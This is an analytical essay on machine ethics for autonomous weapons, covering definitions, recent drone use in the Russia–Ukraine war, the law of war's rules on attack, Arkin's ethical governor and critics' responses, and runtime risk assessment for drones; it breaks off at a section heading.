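# Machine ethics for autonomous weapons: risk assessment and non-Western values

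## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and machine ethics

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces already own some, mostly systems that shoot down incoming missiles and shells, and since the early 2000s philosophers, lawyers and engineers have argued over whether to allow more. One proposal is to build ethics into the weapon through software that would assess an attack's danger to bystanders, check the attack against rules, and withhold fire where the rules forbid it. Supporters think such a weapon might comply with the law better than soldiers do and kill fewer civilians. Opponents reply that a machine cannot make the judgements the rules require, or should not be allowed to. People who take the proposal seriously also disagree about whether the rules should come from Western ethics alone or also from traditions such as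 Confucian, Buddhist, Islamic, Hindu and Ubuntu thought.

### Selecting and attacking

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention. It calls selecting and attacking "critical functions", and the definition depends only on these two. In the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), selecting means searching for or detecting, identifying, tracking and choosing a target, and attacking means using force against, neutralising, damaging or destroying it. A drone that takes off, follows a map and flies home without a pilot is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person selects its targets. The definition does cover a ship's gun that detects an approaching missile and fires at it without human intervention, however simple the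 gun's software. It also covers some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area until a target appears.

Governments have not agreed on this definition. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares twelve official definitions from 2012 to 2020 and finds that they emphasize quite different features. In 2016, France reserved the term for systems with no link to the chain of command and added that none existed. China's 2018 list of defining features included being impossible to stop once started and killing regardless of conditions and targets. A government that defines the term this narrowly can support a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up any weapons it already has.

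Diplomats negotiate the definition of these weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (the GGE on LAWS), under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The draft in the group's *Rolling text* (2025) covers a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* lists the verb "identify" among the most debated issues of one week of talks. Each added verb narrows the definition, because a weapon must do one more thing without human intervention to be covered.

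At the group's session of 31 August to 4 September 2026, the Chair recorded two understandings, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The first is that whether a system counts depends on what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. The second is that a weapon still counts if people give it only a category of targets and the system determines which objects in that category to hit. This does not apply when the people planning the attack have themselves picked out a particular formation. Software that only recommends targets to a person, as Israel has reportedly used in Gaza, fell outside the draft examined by researchers at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. All of this remains provisional. In November 2026 states gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees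 progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### How far autonomy reached in 2025 and 2026

Drones under full human control still cause most drone casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both sides have been adding autonomy, largely because jamming cuts the radio link between pilot and drone. A common addition is target lock. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a Ukrainian crew that sent a Bumblebee, a small quadcopter, against an abandoned storehouse where a Russian drone team had apparently moved in. The navigator confirmed the target by checking the camera image against a digital map. The pilot then flipped a switch, and the software held the building in the frame, corrected course and speed, and flew the drone into the wall after the link had failed. The maker's documents record more than 1,000 combat flights, and pilots say the current number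 is several times higher. The Bumblebee completes its attack on its own, but a person selects the target, so it is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition.

A Russian drone that exploded in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing a 19-year-old student and two men, seems to have chosen its own target. Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, describes how the drones are believed to work: an operator programs the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks picks the final target. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă* adds that this drone hit a wall on its way in.

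The evidence comes from one side of the war. Ukrainian officials and experts examined the wreckage, found no antenna and a computer that sells for a few hundred dollars, and read the code. Reporters photographed such computers in two other drones, but the New York Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed. Accounts also differ on what to call the attack. Semafor titled its report *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), while the weapons technology expert Amy McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, calls it "partial autonomy" because people picked the general area. The two accounts largely agree on the facts but differ on whether sending a drone to a petrol station already counts as selecting its target.

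McAuliffe puts Russia's V2U drone at the far end of the range. Russia fielded it in early 2025, and it can select and attack targets after launch. Versions from late 2025 had no hardware for outside communication, so nobody could steer them or call them back. Ukraine has used a drone with similar abilities in strikes on Crimea, according to its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, but does not mass-produce it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) cites an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test around mid-2024, near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. McAuliffe discusses what is probably the same episode and notes that the drones may have followed a programme rather than selected targets themselves. There are no reliable numbers, but she interprets reports as suggesting that drones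 with AI guidance make up a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed.

### Three rules for an attack

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, already applies to all of these weapons. States agree on this but disagree on whether they need new rules as well, bdnews24 (2026) reported. The law places its duties on states and individuals, not on machines, so the legal question is whether the humans who send a drone can meet their duties while the drone selects the target. The main text is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. Turkey and the United States, among others, have not joined it, but most lawyers regard its core rules on attack as customary law that binds every state. Three of those rules matter most here, and they differ in how much of each a sensor and a computer could settle by measurement.

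Distinction is the rule that attacks may be directed only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. Applying it depends partly on recognizing targets, which software can do reasonably well for tanks and warships, objects the ICRC calls military "by nature". Other objects are military only because of how they are used, and an image is not enough to establish that. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carried military personnel for a time but had returned to purely civilian use before the strike. The bus would look the same from the air in either use.

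People are harder to classify than objects because their legal protection can change with what they do and the condition they are in. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a fighter gains it by surrendering or being too badly wounded to fight. An observer has to infer a person's status from conduct and surroundings. Taddeo and Blanchard, citing earlier critics, write that present systems cannot analyse context precisely enough to do so. The ICRC goes further and finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it sets no numerical threshold for doubt. Distinction therefore requires judgement as well as measurement when the potential target is a person or an object in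 mixed use.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Of the three rules, it most plainly demands judgement. Armed forces have long used software to estimate blast effects and likely casualties, but the comparison itself cannot be settled by measurement because civilian lives and military advantage have no common unit. Two experienced commanders with the same estimates can reach different answers in good faith. The rule also applies to what the attacker could expect at the time, so a reckless attack does not become lawful because it happens to kill nobody.

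Precautions in attack are duties about how to plan and carry out an attack. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low, give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Many of these duties require steps that a person either took or did not take, so compliance is easier to check than with proportionality. But someone still has to judge what is "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. The duty to cancel is hard to meet with the drones described above. Once a Bumblebee has lost its link, no pilot can call off the attack if a family steps out of the door. Either the crew must have had good reason beforehand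 to think that no family was there, or the drone must be able to break off by itself.

### What machine ethics adds

Machine ethics is the attempt to make a machine's own choices conform to ethical standards. In an autonomous weapon, these are the choices the software makes after launch in response to whatever its sensors pick up. Whether an engineer should work on the V2U, and whether an officer should launch one towards a town, are separate questions about the ethics of the people who build and use the machine. Because an attack can be lawful and still wrong, machine ethics also goes beyond the law of war.

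The simplest approach is for the designers to fix limits in advance. An anti-missile gun might fire only at objects above a certain speed in a certain arc of sky, and a drone might disarm itself outside a boundary on the map or after twenty minutes in the air. The designers may have thought hard about airliners and fishing boats when they chose those limits, but the machine has no representation of either and only compares measurements such as speed with the limits it was given.

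A more ambitious approach is to have the machine represent ethical rules and apply them to the case at hand. The software holds a rule such as "do not attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive", fills in the facts from its sensors and works out whether a proposed attack satisfies it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that can block a lethal action, works this way. *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), by the philosopher James Moor, supplied two terms that are still used, "implicit ethical agent" for a machine whose good behaviour is built in and "explicit ethical agent" for one that reasons with ethical categories. Explicit rules can fit situations that a fixed boundary treats too crudely, for instance by allowing an attack on an empty depot but forbidding it an hour later when workers arrive. They also need far more information,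 and software that mistakes a clinic for a barracks can follow a sound rule and still attack the clinic.

Designers must also choose where the rules come from. Programmers can code them as written conditions and numbers, which lets a lawyer read the specification and object to a particular line. Alternatively, designers can collect thousands of targeting scenarios with the verdicts of military lawyers and train a system until its verdicts match theirs. A learned system will return an answer even in a case that no programmer foresaw, but nobody can inspect it to see how much weight it gives a civilian life, and its answers reflect the outlook of whoever supplied the verdicts. In an official position that Taddeo and Blanchard reproduce, France considered it unrealistic to pre-program every scenario of a military operation and therefore expected that an autonomous weapon would most likely have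 to learn for itself.

Learning values is different from learning to recognise things. Antena 3 explains that designers can train a targeting system on thousands of images until it recognises categories such as "military truck" or "person". The Zaporizhzhia drone had apparently learned what a propane tank looks like, and the experts who read its code found the kinds of targets it had been trained to attack. Meduza's account mentions nothing in the code that checked whether people were standing next to the tank, so on that account the drone used machine learning but had no machine ethics.

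### A person beside a lorry

A hypothetical case makes the proposals easier to compare. A drone flying over a village road in a war zone detects a person carrying a long object beside a parked lorry, with a house nearby. It can fire, wait or warn, perhaps by using a loudspeaker or flying low over the road. Suppose for now that jamming has cut its communications link, so no operator can make the decision.

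The long object could be a rifle, a spade or a length of pipe. Even if it is a rifle, the person could be a farmer guarding his animals or a soldier on his way to surrender. The lorry, like the ICRC's bus, is hard to classify because it may have carried shells yesterday and potatoes today. There may be children in the house, but the camera cannot see through the roof. The military advantage of an attack depends on things outside the picture, such as whether troops are due along this road tonight.

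Waiting might produce better evidence, such as the person starting to dig, but it might also let a rocket crew drive off and fire at somebody else. A warning helps a civilian who understands it, but it equally helps a fighter.

Some simple arithmetic separates the issues. Leave out the lorry, the house and the warning, and let $p$ be the probability that the person is a fighter. Let $C$ be how bad it is to kill a civilian and $F$ how bad it is to let a fighter go. Firing then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$ and holding fire has an expected cost of $pF$, so firing comes out cheaper whenever

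$$p > \frac{C}{C+F}.$$

If killing a civilian counts as nine times worse than letting a fighter go, a drone's threshold for firing is a probability $p$ of 0.9 that the target is a fighter. If it counts as ninety-nine times worse, the threshold is 0.99. A drone that computes $p = 0.95$ for a man on the road will fire under the first weighting and hold fire under the second, even with the same camera and software.

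The law of war includes a presumption of civilian status and a proportionality test that do not reduce to this inequality. The inequality does help separate two questions that discussions of ethical weapons tend to merge. The first is how a machine should weigh risk, which includes where a figure like 0.95 comes from, whether anyone should trust it on a road unlike those in the training images, and what the machine should do when it is unsure. The second is whose values should fix the weights. Better sensors can improve $p$, but they do not help anyone choose between nine and ninety-nine, and an engineer, a villager and a general might each choose differently.

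## Rules built into a weapon to withhold fire

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology produced the best-known design for a weapon that checks its own attacks against written rules. He proposed the project in 2006 to the US Army Research Office, which gave him a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. The magazine reported that it was unclear whether the Pentagon would ever use the result.

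Arkin's design has four parts, listed in an abstract reproduced on *robot ethics*, a page by the arts and research network FoAM. An ethical governor blocks unethical attacks at the last moment. The software that proposes attacks has its own ethical limits. An ethical adaptor changes the weapon's behaviour after an attack goes wrong, and a responsibility advisor shows operators the responsibility they accept when they launch the weapon.

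### The ethical governor

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that they named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. When a proposal arrives, one module turns sensor readings, maps and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders have authorised attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts these statements to a shared memory called the blackboard, and a second module compares them with a list of constraints.

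Each constraint contains a logical condition and a plain-language explanation for the operator. The condition for the ban on attacking cultural property, for example, is true when the weapon has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Some constraints are prohibitions, which come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell a force when it may shoot. The others are obligations, which come only from the rules of engagement and might require the weapon to attack enemy convoys, for instance.

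Write $F$ for the set of prohibitions, $O$ for the set of obligations and $E$ for the evidence on the blackboard. The governor lets a proposed attack $a$ go forward only if

$$\big(\forall f \in F:\ \neg f(a,E)\big)\ \wedge\ \big(\exists o \in O:\ o(a,E)\big).$$

The weapon may fire only if no prohibition applies to the attack and at least one obligation does, so a weapon with an empty list of obligations can never fire. Before this check starts, the weapon must also have identified the target with a certainty above a threshold set for the mission, and after the check it must find a proportionate way to attack. If any condition fails, the governor blocks the attack. If a prohibition is the reason, the governor also reports which one to the planning software and the operator.

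Requiring an obligation is unusual, because the law of war permits certain attacks without obliging commanders to make them. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, defend the requirement on grounds of responsibility. If the weapon can fire only where a written order requires it, an officer can read the orders beforehand and know what they authorise. But a soldier who may shoot can still decide that the shot is pointless. Arkin's algorithm has no further step at which the weapon could hold back once an obligation applies, no prohibition does and the damage is acceptable.

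In the case of the person with the long object on the village road, the governor rules out an attack if the estimated certainty that this is a fighter falls below the threshold, but the design allows the drone to manoeuvre for a better view. If the certainty is high enough, the road lies inside a kill zone and the map shows no clinic or mosque nearby, the decision depends on the drone's orders. If it has orders to attack armed men beside vehicles, it moves on to the proportionality step. If its only order is to attack convoys, it holds fire, because one parked lorry is not a convoy.

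The possible children in the house are harder to handle. The camera cannot see through the roof, so the blackboard contains no statement about them, and neither the prohibitions nor the damage estimate can take them into account. Unless the designers make missing information count against firing, the governor will treat a house whose occupants are unknown as empty. The jammed link makes this worse, because an operator who knows about the children cannot order the weapon to stop.

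*Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, which discusses Arkin's work, makes this point more generally. It argues that a robot needs more than ethical rules to behave ethically. The robot must also solve the frame problem in moral situations, which roughly means working out which of countless facts matter, and infer what the people working with it believe and intend. The paper uses a deliberately simple setting to show how much of this reasoning a robot needs even to obey simple rules.

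### Choosing the weapon and the firing position

The governor uses a component called the collateral damage estimator to address proportionality. It follows the political philosopher Michael Walzer's principle that attackers must actively try to reduce civilian deaths and may not simply excuse them as unintended. As Arkin and colleagues describe it, the estimator searches the available weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for a combination that is likely to destroy the target with little other damage.

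The prototype starts its search with the most effective weapon. It goes through the positions from which that weapon would destroy the target and discards any that break a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. It estimates casualties and structural damage for the remaining positions and keeps the one with the lowest total. If that total is too high for the target's importance, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack.

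The search stops at the first weapon that passes, so it finds the least harmful position for that weapon but does not check whether a smaller weapon would also have worked and done less harm. The duty of precaution requires that comparison too, so leaving it out is a flaw, though one that would be easy to fix.

A larger problem is defining "too high." The prototype uses a table that grades military necessity from one to five, allowing no collateral damage at level one and even "high" collateral damage at level five. Someone therefore has to weigh civilian lives against military advantage in advance and enter the result in the table. Arkin's group calls the current values hypothetical, so a real weapon would need others, and the design includes no method for finding them.

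### What the simulations tested

Arkin's group ran the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft finds enemy fighters gathered at a funeral inside a kill zone. The software that proposes attacks is set to attack every enemy it identifies, so it proposes one. The governor detects that the fighters are near a cemetery, which counts as a cultural landmark, so it blocks the attack and reports the reason.

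The group also simulated a convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a taxi to its south. The aircraft was under orders to attack convoys. The governor rejected a bomb release that would have damaged the hospital and found another that would spare both buildings but might still kill the people in the taxi. The target was important enough to allow a low level of collateral damage, so the governor permitted the attack.

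These runs show that the logic works on the inputs it receives, but they don't test whether a real sensor could supply those inputs, because the simulation gave the aircraft the identity of the fighters and the location of the cemetery. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption. They write that accurate identification, with a measure of its own uncertainty, is beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expect machines to surpass people eventually.

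The funeral scenario is also little evidence of whether machines would do better than soldiers, because the governor reached the same decision that people had already made. The scenario is based on a real event from 2006, when American forces saw a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and declined to bomb them.

### Simulated guilt

After an attack, the ethical adaptor compares the damage done with the damage the governor predicted. If the difference exceeds a set margin, the adaptor raises a number that Arkin and colleagues call guilt, though they add in a footnote that the robot does not feel anything. As the number rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, the most destructive first. At a maximum value it switches off all of them, and the robot can then do only work such as reconnaissance. The number never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor.

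The amount of guilt added after an attack is

$$\text{guilt} = a(\beta - \theta), \qquad \beta = \sum_k \sigma_k \beta_k + \tau,$$

where the $\beta_k$ are kinds of harm, the $\sigma_k$ are their weights, $\tau$ comes from operator input and $\theta$ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The factor $a$ lies between 0 and 1 and gets smaller as the mission gets more important.

In the published example, a robot helicopter carries guided bombs, missiles and a chain gun. It bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Troops on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter's own sensors show a badly damaged building. Each civilian casualty has a weight of 1. Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed have a weight of 50, and excess damage to buildings has a weight of 25. With $a = 0.75$, and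 with $\tau$ and $\theta$ adding nothing, the sum is

$$0.75 \times (2 \times 1 + 1 \times 50 + 1 \times 25) = 57.75.$$

This exceeds the limit for the bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The helicopter then attacks a second target with missiles and again causes more civilian casualties than it predicted. This brings it to the maximum of 100, and the adaptor switches off all its weapons.

Arkin and colleagues say they chose these numbers arbitrarily. Of the 57.75, the two deaths themselves contribute only 1.5, and almost all the rest comes from harm beyond the permitted level. If the target had been important enough to allow the same deaths, they would have added only 1.5. At that rate, the helicopter could kill 133 civilians before it lost its last weapon. The adaptor mainly corrects bad forecasts, so "guilt" is a misleading name.

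The adaptor also needs somebody to observe the harm. In the example, nearby troops found the bodies, but a drone with a jammed link would have to count the dead with its own camera. Many of the drones in Ukraine, including the Bumblebee, destroy themselves in their first attack. The adaptor could restrain such drones only if it passed the guilt from one drone to the next.

### The responsibility advisor

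The responsibility advisor is a series of screens an operator must complete before a mission. The operator logs in with a name, a military number and the date of their last training, and the system checks whether they may run the mission. They pick a mission that a commander has already approved. They read and accept each obligation in turn and any prohibition that has changed since their training, and they also read news reports of related cases. Finally, they type their name to accept responsibility.

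Arkin and colleagues designed the system partly to answer the philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument that nobody could fairly be blamed for a war crime by a fully autonomous weapon. They reply that people can take responsibility if the system makes clear beforehand what they are taking responsibility for. This reply works best for harm that follows from the orders on the screen. It seems much weaker when the weapon mistakes a farmer for a fighter, because no screen could have shown the operator beforehand that this would happen.

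The advisor also lets operators override the governor. One operator can stop an attack immediately. To allow an attack that the governor has blocked, two authorised people must approve it separately, and the operator must first read and tick off each violated constraint. The system then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues add that it may be wise to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

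In a small test of the advisor, an experimenter played an untrained user and tried two missions, one modelled on the funeral and the other on footage of an Apache helicopter crew ordered to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the relevant rules in both. The group left it to later experiments to test whether reading such screens changes how people behave.

### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

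In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin argues for building such rules into weapons. He assumes that wars will continue and that armed forces will use autonomous weapons in them. He does not expect these weapons to behave perfectly, but he claims that they can obey the law of war better than soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

Arkin's first premise is that soldiers often behave badly, even with training. He relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% of them reported mistreating civilians, by damaging property or hitting or kicking someone unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian.

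These numbers are bad, but the survey covered attitudes, beatings and broken property. It did not measure how often soldiers shoot at the wrong person, which is the error an armed drone is most likely to make. Without that rate, nobody can say how good a machine has to be to make this error less often than soldiers do.

Arkin next traces much of this behaviour to states of mind that machines do not have, such as anger and panic. In the same survey, soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians, and losing a comrade was linked to more violations. He also thinks the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly because of "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe.

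Arkin's governor would not act out of anger, but his own list of reasons why people kill civilians includes genocide, the punishment of populations and the strategic usefulness of terror, which are often policies. A government that wants to kill civilians can write the governor's obligations to suit that aim and delete its prohibitions, and the governor will apply the rules that are left. Arkin also cites a study of American soldiers in the Second World War which found that only 15% of 400 men had fired at enemy positions in an engagement, a figure that historians have disputed. If the figure is even roughly right, some of the restraint in past wars came from soldiers who did not want to kill, and a governor would not reproduce it.

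A better premise is that a machine does not need to protect itself. A soldier at a checkpoint who waits to see whether an approaching car is dangerous may be killed, so soldiers sometimes shoot first. A drone can wait, and if it misjudges the danger, its owner loses only the drone. Arkin and colleagues say that a robot should put civilian lives ahead of its own survival, although they concede that nobody can guarantee its makers will build it that way. On the village road, a drone that need not protect itself can fly low for a closer look, but a real rocket crew may get away while it waits.

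The argument then depends on its last premise, that machines will come to perceive a battlefield better than people do. Arkin expects this from better sensors, such as radar that works through walls, and from computers that combine data from many sources faster than a person can. But his list of unsolved problems includes telling fighters from civilians and turning the law into a form that machines can use, and he says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. So the argument gives a reason to do the research, but it supports using the weapon only if the research succeeds.

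One of his reasons is that robots working alongside soldiers could watch for violations by everyone and report them, and that their presence might itself deter violations. An unarmed drone with a camera could do the same.

### Minimally just weapons

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz make the much more modest proposal that autonomous systems should not commit humanitarian errors or attack their own side. They would use a preventive form of AI to avert attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who signal surrender. A missile heading for a building would break off its attack if it detected a red cross on the roof. They call this approach "minimally just", and in the abstract of the article's Chinese translation, *人工智慧武器化的道德議題* (2019), they rate it above every "maximally just" design proposed so far. Galliott also argues that fears about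 speculative AI have held back improvements that would make today's weapons comply better with the law.

The two designs need very different recognition abilities. Arkin's governor has to identify the target as an enemy and estimate how many civilians an attack would kill, and it needs information on nearby protected things and the target's importance. A minimally just weapon has to recognise only a short list of things that the law protects from attack, many of which are deliberately easy to recognise. For example, armies paint red crosses on ambulances, and soldiers raise their hands to surrender.

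Arkin's drone and a minimally just missile also differ in what happens when recognition fails. If the drone cannot identify a target, the target stays below the certainty threshold and the drone does not fire. If smoke prevents the missile from detecting the red cross, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. The missile is therefore no worse than the one it replaces, as long as its users do not become careless because they trust the software to catch their mistakes.

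In the village road example, a minimally just weapon would not stop an attack that somebody had ordered, even if the person is a farmer with a spade. The lorry has no red cross, the house has no marking and the person has not raised their hands. Most civilians carry no protective sign, so this design leaves most of the problem of distinction to the people who choose the target. It would help in a narrower set of cases, such as an attack on a hospital that planners had mistaken for something else. An enemy could also illegally paint a red cross on an ammunition store, and both this software and Arkin's governor would need a way to handle that.

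### The dispute over distinction

In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey doubts that any machine can supply what a design like Arkin's needs. He questions the sensors, pointing out that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras just by wearing hooded jackets, and that a battlefield seen from the air is much harder to monitor. His deeper objection is that the law gives no specification of a civilian that a computer could use. A programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense to identify civilians, and the 1977 Protocol essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant.

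This objection is serious for the governor, because all of the governor's reasoning starts from the premise that the weapon has identified its target. It is less serious for a minimally just weapon, since a programmer can specify a red cross. But that design avoids the objection largely because it does not try to recognise ordinary civilians.

Machine learning, which was much less developed when Arkin designed the governor, offers a partial answer. Software can learn to recognise lorries without a written definition. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks this way, using a computer worth a few hundred dollars. Recognising kinds of objects is now cheap enough to put on a drone that destroys itself. But appearance does not determine whether someone is a civilian. The ICRC's bus looks the same whether it carries soldiers or schoolchildren, so software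 could not learn the difference from any number of pictures of buses. The accounts of these strikes also describe what the drones hit but do not give the software's error rates, so we cannot tell from them how often it would confuse a farmer with a fighter.

Some critics accept that the problem is much easier in some settings. Deep under the sea, for example, a weapon may have no civilian object to hit by mistake. In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow (2016) grants that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted domains is stronger than critics have acknowledged, but he still thinks such targeting fails to respect the enemy's humanity.

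The most thorough recent reply is a legal argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review. Wood argues that critics have misread the principle, which governs attacks and places the duty on the people who make them. A bomb cannot tell a civilian from a soldier either, but dropping one can be lawful if the people who drop it have chosen the target properly. The legal question about an autonomous weapon is therefore where and when a commander may use it, given what it can and cannot recognise. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood (2024) similarly objects to critics who treat reliability as one simple measure.

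For tanks, radars and warships, Wood treats distinction as mostly object recognition, with the commander responsible for knowing whether the area contains, say, bulldozers that the weapon might mistake for tanks. A soldier who wants to surrender has to express this clearly, so a machine needs to recognise raised hands or a white flag, not infer the soldier's intent. For the wounded, the legal test is what an attacker should have recognised with the information reasonably available, which is less for a pilot than for an infantryman in the same trench. Because the law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, he thinks autonomous weapons arguably need at least minimal means of recognising people who are out of the fight, or must be used in a way that addresses this requirement. Such minimal recognition is close to what Galliott and Scholz want to build.

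Wood's hardest case is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. A bomb would kill everyone. The alternative is a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well but weapons less well. Wood expects it to shoot three to five civilians because it will mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. He argues that using the drone is lawful if the bomb would be, and that the law may even require it because fewer civilians die. One objection is that the drone picks out a cleaner and shoots her, whereas the bomb would kill her incidentally. Wood replies that a drone is not an agent and cannot target anyone in the legal sense, so the attacker is the commander, who is targeting the building.

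If the bomb and the drone are the only options, it is hard to prefer the bomb. But Wood's argument depends on the building being a lawful target as a whole, which lets Wood treat the drone's mistakes inside it as incidental harm. A public road is not a military objective, so if a commander sends the same drone along one to look for armed people, each person it selects seems to need a separate justification. The rule that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt then applies directly to the farmer. A commander who knows that the drone mistakes mops for rifles has reason for doubt every time it reports a rifle.

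Wood's claims about what machines can already recognise are also less well supported than his legal argument. He cites works from 2016 and 2020 for the claim that machines can match clothing to an enemy uniform. For the recognition of surrender, he cites two 2015 articles about South Korean sentry guns, and in a note he says only that these systems "are claimed" to recognise several signs of it. Even if the claims are right, a sentry gun on a closed border has an easier task than a drone over a village.

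Wood recommends caution in wars where fighters look like civilians. He accepts that machines probably will not be able, in practice, to tell them apart when no fighting is going on, and says that people cannot do it either. Attackers must then often hold fire until somebody takes a direct part in the fighting. A conservatively programmed weapon would look for simple evidence of this, such as a person aiming a weapon at friendly troops or civilians. It would miss lookouts and people laying bombs, whose part in the fighting is harder to see.

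By that standard, the drone on the village road does not fire, since the person is only standing beside a lorry with a long object. Sharkey would not let it fire either. Wood and Sharkey disagree about a great deal, but in this case mainly about whether a weapon that must hold fire so often is still worth having. Wood thinks it is, because the same army can also use it lawfully against tanks.

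## Risk calculated by the machine during a mission

Arkin's ethical governor has the weapon calculate in flight the certainty that its target is a fighter, and blocks the attack if that certainty is too low. This is a form of runtime risk assessment, in which a machine calculates during operation how dangerous its present situation and possible actions are. Engineers also use the term for work on the risk that the aircraft itself will fail and hurt somebody. That work also appears in the literature on ethical weapons, where it is easy to mistake for a method of deciding whom to shoot.

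### Risk areas around an aircraft

In *Safety unit-based safe behavior assurance for autonomous and semi-autonomous aerial systems* (2017), Hägele and Söffker proposed a "safety unit" that supervises an aircraft and keeps its behaviour safe. In 2020, they published a technique that divides the space around the aircraft into areas of different risk and redraws them in flight according to the current reliability of the aircraft's hardware. The safety unit starts an emergency action if necessary.

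Reliability is the new element, since engineers had usually drawn such areas without considering whether the aircraft was still in good working order. A margin of five metres from the nearest person, for example, might be enough for a drone in good condition but far too small for one with a failing motor.

Their method of estimating reliability is inspired by IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. The standard grades a safety function by how rarely it may fail dangerously. For a function in continuous use, the strictest grade allows less than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. Engineers normally make such estimates when designing a system, but Hägele and Söffker's aircraft makes them during flight.

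An invented example shows why the timing matters. Suppose a drone has eight motors and can fly with seven but not with six. Each motor has a probability $q$ of 0.001 of failing before the drone lands, independently of the others. The drone crashes only if at least two motors fail, which has the probability

$$1-(1-q)^8-8q(1-q)^7 \approx 28q^2 \approx 0.00003.$$

If one motor stops, a single further failure is enough to bring the drone down, with a probability of about $7q$, or 0.007. The risk is about 250 times greater than before, although nothing outside the aircraft has changed. An estimate made at the design stage would not reflect this increase, but a safety unit that detects the dead motor can keep the drone further away from people or land it.

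Hägele and Söffker report that their approach worked in simulation. Simulation is a sensible first test of the logic but weak evidence about real aircraft, because a simulated motor fails only in ways its programmers thought of.

This technique has nothing to do with targets. Even so, *Meaningful Human Control of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Riebe, Schmid and Reuter, 2020) lists Hägele and Söffker under machine ethics in its review of research on such weapons. It cites another simulation study that the pair presented in 2017, and fairly describes it as a way to make an autonomous system behave more safely in its surroundings. The label has some basis, since safety is a value, but readers of that list could easily expect software that weighs human lives before an attack.

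Hägele and Söffker define safe behaviour as freedom from unacceptable risk to the aircraft and its environment. That environment includes both a family in a house and an enemy soldier. Taken literally, the definition would stop an armed drone from ever firing, because every shot endangers something around it. To permit some shots, designers would have to specify whom the drone may harm, a decision flight-safety engineers never have to make.

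An armed drone also needs flight safety, because if it loses two motors above a school, it can kill children without having selected a target. But flight safety is not enough, since a drone that works perfectly can still fly into the wrong house.

### NASA's flights over virtual crowds

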